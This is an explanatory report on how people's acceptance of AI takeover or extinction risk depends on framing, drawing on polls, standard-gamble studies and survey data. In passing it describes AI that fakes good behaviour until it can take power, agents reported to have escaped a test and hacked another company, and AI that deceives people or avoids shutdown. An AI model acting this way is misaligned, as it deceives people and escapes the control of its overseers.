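# How people's willingness to accept a risk of AI takeover depends on how the risk and the outcome are described

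## What does it mean to accept a risk of AI takeover?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain lasting control over the world against human wishes, whether or not people die. The worry is mostly about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI systems that can outsmart people, and whose goals conflict with human interests, may prefer a world they control and may fake good behaviour until they can take power. According to the paper, there is no widely agreed way to prevent this, and leading experts consider the risk substantial.

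Superintelligence might also bring enormous benefits, and people differ over how much risk those benefits would justify. Someone accepts a risk of AI takeover if, at stated odds, they would rather build superintelligence than face whatever would happen otherwise. Visitors to one website can vote on a simple version of this choice. They imagine that experts know how to build superintelligence and will do so only if a majority of the world votes yes. If it is built, there is a 90% chance of a utopia in which medicine cures every disease, people live as long as they want and everyone is richer than the richest person alive today. There is also a 10% chance that every human on Earth dies.

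### The five parts of the question

To decide whether to accept a risk of AI takeover, people need to know how likely takeover is, what the bad and good outcomes would be, what happens if they refuse the gamble, and who is deciding for whom. A sensible person might decide differently if any of these changed.

The vote specifies a single probability, so a yes or no is little evidence of where a voter's limit lies. Someone who votes yes at 10% might stop at 11% or at 60%. The acceptance threshold, the highest probability of the bad outcome at which a person would still choose to go ahead, is more informative. Health researchers look for such thresholds with the standard gamble. *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place*, a study of breast reconstruction, gives its basic wording: what percent risk of immediate death would you accept for perfect health? The interviewer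 starts with good odds and worsens them, from 95/5 to 90/10 and so on, until the participant prefers the certain option.

The vote pairs the death of everyone with a very generous utopia, but voters have to fill in some of the details. Voters who suspect that humans would no longer be in charge of the utopia, or who doubt that wealth and very long lives would make people happy, are weighing the risk against a less valuable outcome than the wording suggests.

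The alternative is even vaguer. A majority for "no" stops the project, but the wording doesn't specify whether life continues as it is now, whether the ban is permanent, or whether a later vote might come with better odds. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. Both could carry the same chance of death, but a dying patient may have good reason to choose the operation, while a healthy person has nothing to gain by pulling the trigger.

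*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a forum post, models this as a choice of when to switch on a superintelligent system. Humanity faces a constant yearly risk of extinction until it switches the system on, after which the system protects it if all goes well. Waiting exposes people to more of this background risk but gives them time to make the system safer. The best time to switch it on is when the added background risk from waiting another year would cancel out the gain in safety. If the danger of the system shrinks at a yearly rate d and the background risk is r, the highest risk worth taking is r / (r + d). With a danger that shrinks by 10% a year and a background risk of 0.1% a year, this is about 1%. With a background risk of 1% a year, it is about 9%, even though the system is no safer.

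The model also applies when some people decide for others. A government that fears its own destruction in a nuclear war may count that danger as its background risk, even if humanity would survive the war. It will then accept a risk of AI takeover that is too high for everyone else. Company leaders can also decide for others. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström observes that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has more influence than almost anyone on whether Häggström, aged 58, will reach 65 or die first in an AI apocalypse. In the online vote, everyone at least has a say, but a majority yes still binds those who vote no.

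Some evidence suggests that people choose differently for others than for themselves. In *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2026) presented gambles to about 300 people in the United Kingdom, with quotas for age, sex and party. In one gamble, participants imagined a life with serious mental and physical health problems, and chose between keeping it and taking a chance on a somewhat better life at some risk of death. The risk started at 1 in 2 and fell in stages until they accepted, to as low as 1 in a million. The median result corresponds to accepting a risk of 1 in 5 and refusing 1 in 2. When participants chose as policymakers for a whole population that included themselves, the median result corresponds to accepting 1 in 100 and refusing 1 in 10.

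This large drop suggests that a threshold measured for a person's own life will overstate the risk the same person would accept on behalf of humanity. The comparison is imperfect because the policymakers' gamble would kill a fraction of the population and leave the rest better off, whereas extinction would kill everyone. These are also stated preferences, meaning what people say they would choose in a hypothetical case, and participants might choose differently if lives depended on it.

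### Takeover with and without mass death

The online vote is about extinction, and its wording doesn't mention takeover. The two are easy to confuse because many accounts of takeover end with everyone dead. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction from other possible outcomes. Extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity permanently loses any meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic way to regain it, though people may survive and even prosper materially. In an irreversible collapse of civilisation, people may survive but lose the capacity to rebuild a viable human future.

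A takeover is a change in who controls the world, whereas extinction and disempowerment describe what happens to people. If AI systems take control and leave humans alive, the humans are disempowered, even if they live comfortably. If the systems kill everyone, either immediately or much later, the takeover ends in extinction. One scenario in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models the growth and dangers that AI might bring, assumes a 10% chance of extinction immediately upon takeover and, if humanity survives that, a further 10% chance 50 years later. Humanity would then survive both dangers in 81% of takeovers. These figures are assumptions, not forecasts, but they show that a 10% chance of takeover and a 10% chance of extinction can be very different risks.

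Severe harm and human disempowerment can both happen without an AI takeover. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people could do severe harm with AI systems that have little autonomy. They also describe gradual disempowerment, in which institutions hand over more and more decisions until they can no longer take them back. Delegation alone would not count as disempowerment, since people who can still replace or overrule a system have kept their power.

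We therefore can't infer a person's answer about takeover from their answer to the online vote alone. Someone who refuses a 10% chance of extinction might accept a 10% chance of takeover if they expected to live decently under AI rule. Someone else might consider permanent subjection worse than death and refuse both.

### Belief, support and acceptance

Polls on AI often mix three separate questions: how likely people think a catastrophe is, whether they want anyone to build the technology, and what risk they would accept to have it.

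The usual shorthand for the belief is p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, but people use the term in different ways. *What will be the P(doom) of these individuals*, a prediction-market question, restricts it to the probability that misaligned superintelligence (superintelligence with goals its makers did not intend) wipes out humanity. *Stop talking about p(doom)*, an online essay, notes that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI ever kills everyone, and that many people include nuclear war and climate change. A commenter on another post, *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, complains that the term does not distinguish between AI takeover, human extinction and the loss of all value in the future, whose probabilities are likely quite different.

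That post reproduces an objection by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on extinction risk from AI. He says that a useful probability has to be conditional on an action, which matters even when the definition is clear. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that a company builds superintelligence, and a 50% chance that everyone dies if it does. Leaving other dangers aside, their overall p(doom) is 20%. But if they are deciding whether to allow the project, the number to compare with their acceptance threshold is 50%. An interviewer who asks only for p(doom) may get either number.

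Support measures whether people are for or against something. The Live Science reader poll *Do you think we should stop the progress of AI before it becomes a threat to our species* gives no odds, so readers have to rely on their own estimates of the risk. Two readers might both vote to stop for different reasons. One might put the risk at 50% and be willing to accept 20%, while the other puts it at 2% and would accept almost none. Better evidence of safety might change the first reader's vote but not the second's.

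Believing that the risk is high also doesn't always mean rejecting it. In *Mourning a life without AI*, a personal essay, the writer thinks it more likely than not that advanced AI will leave every human on Earth dead within 20 years, but still expects a much better life, on average, than in a world without recent AI progress, because there is some chance of a utopia in which people live for billions of years. This doesn't necessarily mean the writer wants to go ahead, since a person may expect to benefit from a gamble and still think it wrong to impose it on others. But a pollster who took the writer's high p(doom) as a sign of opposition would overlook the expected benefit.

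Questions about acceptance, like the online vote, state the odds so that people's own estimates of the risk shouldn't affect their answers. Those estimates may still have some effect. A voter who thinks the real risk is 80% may find it hard to answer as though it were 10%, and the vote's premise that the experts are confident is unlikely to reassure everyone.

### A formula for the threshold

For a person who weighs outcomes by their probabilities, the threshold follows from three numbers. Let G be the value that the person puts on the good outcome, S the value of the alternative and B the value of the bad outcome. If the bad outcome has probability p, the gamble is worth (1 − p)G + pB on average. The person is indifferent when this equals S, and solving for p gives the threshold:

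p* = (G − S) / (G − B)

The numerator is what the person stands to gain over the alternative, and the denominator is the whole distance between the best and worst outcomes. The formula applies when the alternative lies between the two. Some illustrative values show how it behaves:

| Good outcome (G) | Alternative (S) | Bad outcome (B) | Threshold (p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 0 | 60% |
| 50 | 40 | 0 | 20% |
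| 100 | 40 | −50 | 40% |
| 100 | 90 | 0 | 10% |
| 100 | 40 | −500 | 10% |

If a person values utopia at 100, the present at 40 and extinction at zero, they would accept a takeover risk of up to 60%. Halving the value of utopia cuts this threshold to 20%, because the improvement over the present falls from 60 to 10. The threshold also falls if the bad outcome is worse than zero. A chance of a tolerable life after a takeover would raise the value of the bad outcome, and therefore the threshold.

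The standard gamble in medicine uses the same equation, with a patient's state of health usually serving as the alternative to the gamble. *What utility scores do mental health service users*, a survey about mental illness, gives an example with the same odds as the online vote. Respondents choose between staying in a state such as psychosis for life and taking a gamble with a 10% chance of death and a 90% chance of full health. If a respondent finds it hard to choose, the state has a value of 0.9 on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1.

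At a 10% risk, the formula recommends voting "no" in the online vote only if the loss from the present to extinction is more than nine times the gain from the present to utopia. The last two rows of the table show two voters exactly at that threshold. One values the present at 90% of utopia. The other values it at 40%, but regards extinction as a loss far beyond the end of their own life, perhaps because it also ends the lives of their children and all later generations. A "no" vote alone doesn't show which of these views a voter holds.

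It may also come from someone who does not reason in this way. The formula assumes that people maximise expected value, and many do not. In the textbook case given in *When Irrational Biases Are Smart*, a 50% chance of $20 is worth $10 on average, yet people generally prefer a certain $9. Economists can account for this by letting G, S and B measure how much each outcome matters to the person (its utility) rather than its size in dollars or years. *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures* bases the medical method on expected utility theory for that reason. But the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, quoted in *Knowledge, behaviour, and policy*, found that preferences "systematically violate the axioms" of that theory too. In prospect theory, which they proposed to replace it, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference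 point and overweight small probabilities.

The difference could be large for the 90/10 vote. Cooper and colleagues test their results with a weighting curve from earlier experiments. Under its median settings, a 10% chance of loss counts as about 23%, and a 90% chance of gain as about 67%. A voter who weighed the odds this way would refuse once the loss was three times the gain, rather than nine times as in the formula. But this weighting did not improve the overall fit to the choices in Cooper and colleagues' own survey, so correcting every answer for it would be rash.

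Some of their respondents refused the policymaker's gamble at every probability of death offered, down to 1 in a million. The formula gives a threshold of zero only when the good outcome is no better than the alternative or the bad one is infinitely bad. A person might refuse for the simpler reason that nobody is entitled to gamble with other people's lives, which no values of G, S and B can represent.

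## Do people want superintelligent AI built when no odds are given?

Most Americans oppose building superintelligence when pollsters ask about it without stating any odds. Their opposition is hard to interpret, because respondents have to guess how risky the project would be and what would happen without it.

### Polls on building or banning superintelligence

The newest polls followed months of alarming news. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, revealed that its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that many people in the industry privately fear that superhuman systems could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

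The day after Coxon resigned, the polling firm Data for Progress published a survey of more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill to ban superintelligence. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it, with majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans in favor. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a federal regulator has set safety rules, as Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Respondents had to accept or reject both measures together, so the 68% may include people who wanted the pause and only tolerated the ban. The ban would also apply to systems that can resist human attempts to shut them down, and even someone who hopes for a controllable superintelligence could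 oppose such systems.

In a study reported at the end of October, days before the midterm elections, over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

A year earlier the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, had published a more detailed poll. The research firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and weighted the sample to match the population. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". They also read that proponents expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks.

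The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) found that 64% of respondents opposed developing superhuman AI, at least until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. The 64% includes 30% who said that nobody should ever develop it and 34% who would allow it after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe, as Transformer reported in *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The institute had a stake in the result, since it released the poll alongside a public statement it had organised in favour of a prohibition.

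An amateur pollster who buys questions from a commercial survey service found even stronger opposition. Only 6% of Americans in this poll called building superintelligent AI a good idea, and 75% called it a bad one. On a variant of the question about AI that recursively improves itself, 12% were in favour and 69% against, although such a system might well become superintelligent. The pollster guesses that the extra supporters were going by a general impression, and that superintelligence currently makes a worse one.

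These figures deserve less weight than those of the larger polls. Between 200 and 500 people answered each question, which by itself leaves a margin of error of about 4 to 6 points around the 75%. The survey company's terms forbid customers to publish results under its name, so outsiders can't check its methods. The respondents answer online polls for gift cards. Weighting can match them to the census on age or income, but it can't correct for other differences between people who take paid surveys and people who don't.

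Many of them also didn't expect superintelligence to exist. When the same pollster last ran a separate question, only 35% thought superhuman AI would ever be possible. If both figures hold for the whole population, at least 40% of Americans call superintelligence a bad idea without believing it is possible. In the larger poll, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 67% expected someone to develop superhuman AI, but respondents had read a description that named companies intending to build it.

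### Pausing, slowing down and regulating

Far more people oppose superintelligence than oppose creating AI at all. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% of Americans disagreed with the statement that creating AI would be wrong regardless of the benefits. Most pollsters ask about AI in general, and usually about the pace of its development.

The research firm Public First, polling for Politico, asked people to choose between pausing AI development and continuing it. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the American results. Ipsos, polling for Reuters, asked whether a slowdown would be good or bad. The AP-NORC Center asked whether AI is developing too fast, and the Los Angeles Times reports the results in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In June, before OpenAI's disclosure, the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, had asked voters about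 a temporary ban twice, each time with a different alternative (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026).

| Pollster | Source | Date and sample | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | Los Angeles Times | Published October 2026; US adults | Pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Ipsos | The Straits Times | To 20 September 2026; 1,277 US adults | Slowing AI development | 55% good, 13% bad |
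| Public First | The Blaze | 13–15 September 2026; 2,064 US adults | Pause or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| AI Policy Institute | AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026; 1,007 likely voters | Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute | AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026; 1,007 likely voters | Temporary ban or mandatory safety standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |

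The ban in the last two rows would bar systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. It won easily against no regulation and lost heavily against mandatory standards, a difference of 42 points. The AI Policy Institute concludes that voters were rejecting the lack of regulation more than they were calling for a ban. If so, respondents who are asked only for a yes or no to superintelligence have to guess what the alternative would be, and a large share of the "no" votes may depend on that guess.

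YouGov's survey of 2,051 adults for CBS News in mid-September had similar results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI down, but very few want to stop it completely. Most think the country needs AI to compete, and they hope for medical and scientific breakthroughs.

Opinion in other rich countries looks similar. Public First also polled more than 2,000 people in each of Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France. Between 45% and 51% in each of the six countries favoured a pause, and between 31% and 40% wanted to continue, according to irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). The option to pause included the view that AI is already advanced enough, while the option to continue mentioned large benefits for humanity. Some people may therefore have chosen the pause because they were content with current AI rather than because they feared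 future AI.

Poll results conflict on which age groups are most worried. The AI Policy Institute, which recruited from opt-in web panels, found that concern rose with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those 65 and over. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. The questions and dates differ, but the conflict is large enough to justify caution about any subgroup claim.

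### Has opinion moved since 2023?

The poll results have barely changed since 2023. In September of that year, YouGov surveyed 1,118 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, and 63% of voters said that regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*. That is close to the 64% in the Future of Life Institute's poll two years later and the 68% for the bill in 2026.

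Support for a pause may have been higher in 2023. One survey that year, with fairly neutral wording, estimated that 51% of Americans would support a pause on AI research and 25% would oppose it, and YouGov's polls put support at 58% to 61%. In September 2026, Public First found 48% for a pause and 31% for continuing. But each pollster worded the question differently, which could hide a real shift of several points in either direction.

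Questions asked repeatedly are better evidence, but they cover short periods. In September 2026, Ipsos found that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. Chance could explain that difference with samples of about this size. In the amateur pollster's surveys, the share who thought superhuman AI was possible rose more, from 25% in mid-2025 to 35% about half a year later.

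### Why a "no" does not reveal a threshold

As with the Live Science reader poll, a "no" shows at most that a person's own estimate of the risk is higher than their acceptance threshold. People may answer "no" for at least three reasons, because they think the risk is high, see little value in the benefits, or distrust the developers. Distrust can both raise the estimate and lower the threshold, since careless companies would make a takeover more likely and greedy ones might keep the benefits for themselves. Someone who says "no" out of distrust might accept a considerable risk from developers they trusted.

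Most people seem to see some value in the benefits of superintelligence. In Bryson Gillette's poll, 67% called solving all major scientific challenges a good reason to develop superhuman AI, 66% said the same of creating abundance, and 58% said so of ending disease, ageing and death. People who consider these good reasons may still think the risks outweigh them.

There is more evidence that distrust is the explanation. Ipsos found that 73% of Americans worry that AI companies have not done enough to prevent serious harm. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. Support for a ban also falls sharply once standards are available, which fits distrust because standards constrain the companies but don't make the benefits larger. The drop fits the first explanation almost as well, because people who think the risk is high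 may expect standards to lower it.

Some opposition to superintelligence has nothing to do with takeover, and might remain even if people were certain that AI would never take over. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the AP that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 41% of employed Americans were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or some of their hours because of AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the computer scientist Brian O'Neill notes that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

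Support is also hard to interpret. In Public First's poll, almost half of Donald Trump's 2024 voters said that the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead means taking risks. Some of them may be willing to accept a high risk of takeover. Others may believe that China will build the same systems if America doesn't, in which case refusing would not remove the risk.

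### How likely people think a catastrophe is

If high risk estimates explain the opposition to superintelligence, most opponents should think a catastrophe is likely. Many Americans do see at least a moderate risk. In Public First's poll, 17% said AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Across the six countries, an average of 12% thought destruction almost certain.

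The same poll also asked about a pause, and the answers show that belief can't be the whole explanation. Only 37% of Americans saw the destruction of humanity as almost certain or a significant risk, but 48% wanted a pause, so at least 11% of the sample wanted one without seeing a risk that serious. Another 15% or more saw at least a moderate risk but did not choose a pause, since 63% of the sample saw a risk of that size.

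Other pollsters get very different figures by asking about the same fear in different words. Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in October, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In the same poll, 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. People apparently find this risk, which is closer to gradual disempowerment, much easier to believe in than extinction.

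These answers can't be compared with a numerical threshold because "high risk" doesn't specify a probability. One person might call a 5% chance of extinction high, while another might use the word only for chances above 50%. William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for Congress quoted by Common Dreams, says even a 5% chance of a released bioweapon, entrenched authoritarian rule or a rogue AI taking down the economy is too great. A voter who shares his view could support a ban while thinking all of these outcomes are unlikely.

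Bryson Gillette asked adults to estimate, from 0 to 100, the chance that advanced AI will cause significant harm to humanity if companies develop it without proper safeguards. About two-thirds put it at 61% or more. But significant harm could mean mass unemployment, and the question was about a situation that most respondents wanted to prevent. Their estimates for a carefully regulated project could be much lower.

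The same poll offers some evidence that fear of catastrophe drives opposition. Among people who knew most about what AI can already do, 72% wanted superhuman AI delayed until it is safe or never developed, compared with 49% of those who knew least. The better-informed group was also more likely to call possible extinction a good reason not to develop it (79% versus 48%). However, the knowledge test included questions about whether AI can already deceive people and take steps to avoid being shut down. People who follow warnings about AI would score well on these questions, so the result may reflect exposure to those warnings as much as knowledge of AI.

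Across the whole sample, 66% called extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI but, oddly, 23% called it a bad one. Some of the 23% may have thought extinction too improbable to matter. Others may have misread the scale and meant that extinction would be bad.

When people oppose building superintelligent AI because of the risk, their estimates of that risk help show how much they would accept. Someone who puts the risk at 5% and still refuses has a threshold below 5%. But we learn almost nothing about the threshold of someone who thinks destruction is almost certain, because they would refuse with nearly any threshold.

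### The Harvard audience

Some of the highest numerical estimates come from a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience before and after the event. Nate Soares gave the talk himself, on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys.

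Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They were told to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, so their answers, unlike an ordinary p(doom), estimate the risk of going ahead. The median answer was in the 40–60% range before the event and the 60–80% range afterwards, although the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

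The audience was far from typical. People who attend an evening talk with that title probably already worry about AI, and only about half the audience answered both surveys. In 2023, AI researchers answered a nearly identical question that left out the assumption about companies. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The gap between their answers and the audience's may be partly due to that assumption and to more than two years of progress in AI.

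In the survey before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll and only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. A connection to Harvard alone therefore can't explain the audience's alarm. Only four of the 89 were undergraduates, and about half worked outside academia.

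The answers after the talk are even less representative, since people who have just listened to an hour of argument may feel some pressure to agree with it. Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who considered themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

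Kestin and Soares did not ask whether people wanted superintelligence built or what risk they would accept. If someone with the median estimate opposed building it, we could infer only that their threshold was below about 50%. But the event shows how easily estimates can change. In about an hour, a third of the audience moved to a higher range, and there is little reason to think they also changed their minds about how good a utopia or how bad extinction would be. Opposition in the polls could likewise rise or fall because people's estimates changed, even if their thresholds did not.

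## How much risk do people accept when the odds are stated?

We don't know whether a significant share of people would accept a risk of takeover or extinction in the tens of percent, because no pollster seems to have asked a representative sample. The closest evidence is an Australian survey in which about half of respondents refused a 1% risk of catastrophe, even in return for large benefits. Some people say they would accept a far higher risk, but the known examples are mostly commenters on online forums.

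### Polls that use numbers

PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, keeps a list of more than a dozen public opinion polls from five countries. Its summaries suggest that no pollster asked respondents whether they would accept a stated level of risk in exchange for a benefit. PauseAI has little reason to search for polls in which people accept high risks, so the list may be incomplete.

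When these pollsters use probabilities, they ask how likely people think a catastrophe is. Public First found that people in Britain put the chance of human extinction from AI at 9%. In an American survey, the average estimate for extinction by 2100 was 26%, but the answers were heavily skewed. When the same researchers had earlier asked for a description in words, about two-thirds of Americans called extinction from AI "not at all likely". A minority with very high estimates probably pulls the average up.

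Other pollsters ask how safe AI should be without stating the odds. In a YouGov poll on PauseAI's list, 87% of Britons backed a law that would require developers to prove their systems safe before release. Respondents who want this proof must have some tolerable risk in mind, even though the requirement, taken literally, would rule out any risk. People also expect medicines to be safe, yet many knowingly take drugs with rare fatal side effects. The risk that respondents would tolerate from AI could be one in a thousand or one in a billion.

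Leaving out the odds can make a question hard to answer. One forum user asked others in a poll whether they would slow technological progress to "significantly reduce" the risk of extinction. A respondent objected that this could mean a reduction of 0.01% or 10%. The pollster had meant a drop from 50% to 10%.

### Half of Australians refuse a 1% risk

Michael Noetel's *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026) reports that half of 933 Australians surveyed would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, uses the results to argue for AI regulation. The figures come from a November 2025 technical report, according to the university's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026).

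The refusals imply surprisingly low thresholds. Take a 45-year-old who expects to live to 85 and cares only about how many years they have left. The benefit would raise that number from 40 to 60, and a catastrophe that killed them at once would cut it to zero. By the threshold formula, they should accept a risk of up to 20/60, or 33%. At a risk of 1%, their expected remaining years would rise from 40 to 59.4.

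Half the respondents refused anyway, so most of those who refused were presumably not basing their choice on how many years they could expect to live. Under the formula, people should refuse a 1% risk only if the loss is more than 99 times the gain, compared with nine times in the 90/10 vote. People might see the loss as that much larger if they count later generations or care very little about 20 extra years. Some may have refused on principle, like the people in Britain who turned down the policymaker's gamble at every probability of death.

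Distrust could also explain some of the refusals. Only 23% of the Australians trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, and some of the others may not have believed the stated odds of 1%.

It is also unclear how literally people take a figure like 1%. Many people struggle to tell very small probabilities apart, and some respondents may have read 1% as "a small chance". If so, nearly as many might refuse a risk of 0.1% or 0.01% as refuse one of 1%. Asking about several levels of risk would show whether respondents distinguish between them.

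Noetel doesn't report the highest risk the other half would accept. At most about half the sample could accept a risk in the tens of percent, and the true share is probably much smaller, since some people who would accept 1% would accept no more than 2% or 5%. In the British gambles, the median threshold for a whole population was likewise between 1% and 10%, although the benefit was only a somewhat better life for people in poor health.

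The survey also describes the catastrophe rather vaguely. Noetel's examples of what AI could enable or create are biological weapons, nuclear strikes and threats that nobody has considered yet. A respondent who pictured a pandemic with millions of deaths might accept a 1% chance of that but refuse a 1% chance of extinction, so the share who would refuse a 1% risk of extinction could be well above half.

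If the sample was random, a result of 50% among 933 respondents has a margin of error of about 3 points. But Noetel does not explain in his article how he found the respondents, or give the exact wording or the possible answers. Australians may also be unusually cautious. In polls on PauseAI's list, 80% of Australians considered AI risk a global priority, while 59% of Americans agreed with a statement about the risk of extinction from AI, though the questions may have differed enough to account for the gap.

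Noetel concludes that even the lowest expert estimates of catastrophic risk, around 2%, are far above what the public will tolerate. The gamble question supports this for only about half the public, because the other half did not refuse a 1% risk and some of them may well accept 2%. His two other questions, about delay and aviation, provide stronger evidence.

| What respondents considered | Risk | Benefit | Result |
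|---|---|---|---|
| A gamble on advanced AI | 1% risk of catastrophe | Climate change solved, 20 more years of life | Half refuse |
| A 10-year delay | 0.5% instead of 5% | Lower risk | 80% support the delay |
| A safety standard for AI | As low as in commercial aviation, or lower | None mentioned | 94% expect it |

### Waiting for a safer system

As the table shows, four in five Australians would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. This doesn't establish the highest risk they would accept. Someone who would accept a 30% risk if they had no other choice might still wait ten years to avoid most of a 5% risk. Another supporter might consider even 0.5% too high and want no advanced AI at all.

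But the answers do show that most people would rather wait than take an avoidable risk. If the catastrophe is extinction and only survival matters, the delay is worthwhile as long as the yearly risk of extinction from other causes is below about 0.46%. If that risk is 0.1% a year, humanity's chance of survival would be about 98.5% with the delay and 95% without it. If it is 1% a year, the delay would lower the chance of survival from 95% to about 90%. A respondent who expected a nuclear war soon would therefore have a good reason to oppose the delay.

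Noetel adds that most respondents would support even a 50-year delay, although he doesn't say how much safer it would make AI. Most people now over 40 would die before it ended. If they understood this and still chose to wait, they were giving up any benefit to themselves to protect others. This fits with the refusals at a 1% risk, which are also hard to explain if people consider only how long they themselves will live.

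However, respondents may not have thought about what they were giving up. In Noetel's summary, the delay has no stated downside. Respondents might find the choice harder if they read that waiting ten years would mean ten more years without cures for cancer and dementia.

One forum user who polled others about slowing progress would accept a delay of 1,000 years if it cut the risk of extinction from 50% to 1%, because humanity could always make progress later but could never recover from extinction. One respondent at first agreed completely with slowing down, then changed sides after deciding that people who are never born don't suffer from missing out. The respondent's view of the danger hadn't changed, but they no longer gave the lives of possible future people the same weight as those of people alive now.

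### Is AI 4,000 times too dangerous?

In the survey Noetel reports, 94% of Australians expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel puts the risk of death from flying at 1 in 30 million per flight, or about 150 deaths a year. He writes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than commercial aviation according to expert assessments, and 30,000 times riskier according to AI experts.

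The factor of 4,000 fits a comparison of average deaths per year. Multiplying 150 deaths a year by 4,000 gives 600,000, or about 1,640 a day, which roughly matches Noetel's image of five Dreamliners (large passenger jets) crashing every day. But expert forecasters estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100, which they put at between 2% and 12%, rather than a steady yearly death toll. To convert that probability into deaths per year, we also have to assume how many people the catastrophe would kill.

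Noetel's article doesn't state this assumption, but we can infer it from the article's figures. Over the 75 years to 2100, 600,000 deaths a year is 45 million. For a 2% risk to produce 45 million deaths on average, the catastrophe would have to kill about 2.25 billion people. The same calculation for the factor of 30,000, with a 12% risk, gives about 2.8 billion. The two headline figures are therefore roughly consistent if a typical AI catastrophe kills between a quarter and a third of humanity.

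Other assumptions would lead to very different headlines. If a catastrophe killed all eight billion people, a 2% risk would make AI about 14,000 times as deadly as aviation. If it killed one million people, the factor would be less than two. The result also depends on what kind of flying serves as the comparison:

| Comparison | Aviation | AI | AI risk divided by aviation risk |
|---|---|---|---|
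| Average deaths per year worldwide | 150 | 600,000 | 4,000 |
| One flight and the period to 2100 | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 50 | 600,000 |
| 1,000 flights and the period to 2100 | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 50 | 600 |

The last two rows assume that the catastrophe would kill the person making the comparison. None of the three rows is the single correct comparison, because people fly many times and would face an AI catastrophe perhaps once.

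Even with the most cautious of these factors that involve mass death, AI is far less safe than aviation if the forecasts are right. The forecasts may be wrong, since nobody has ever observed a global AI catastrophe, whereas the aviation figures come from counting crashes over billions of journeys. The image of daily crashes also hides the 98% chance, at a risk of 2%, that nobody dies in such a catastrophe.

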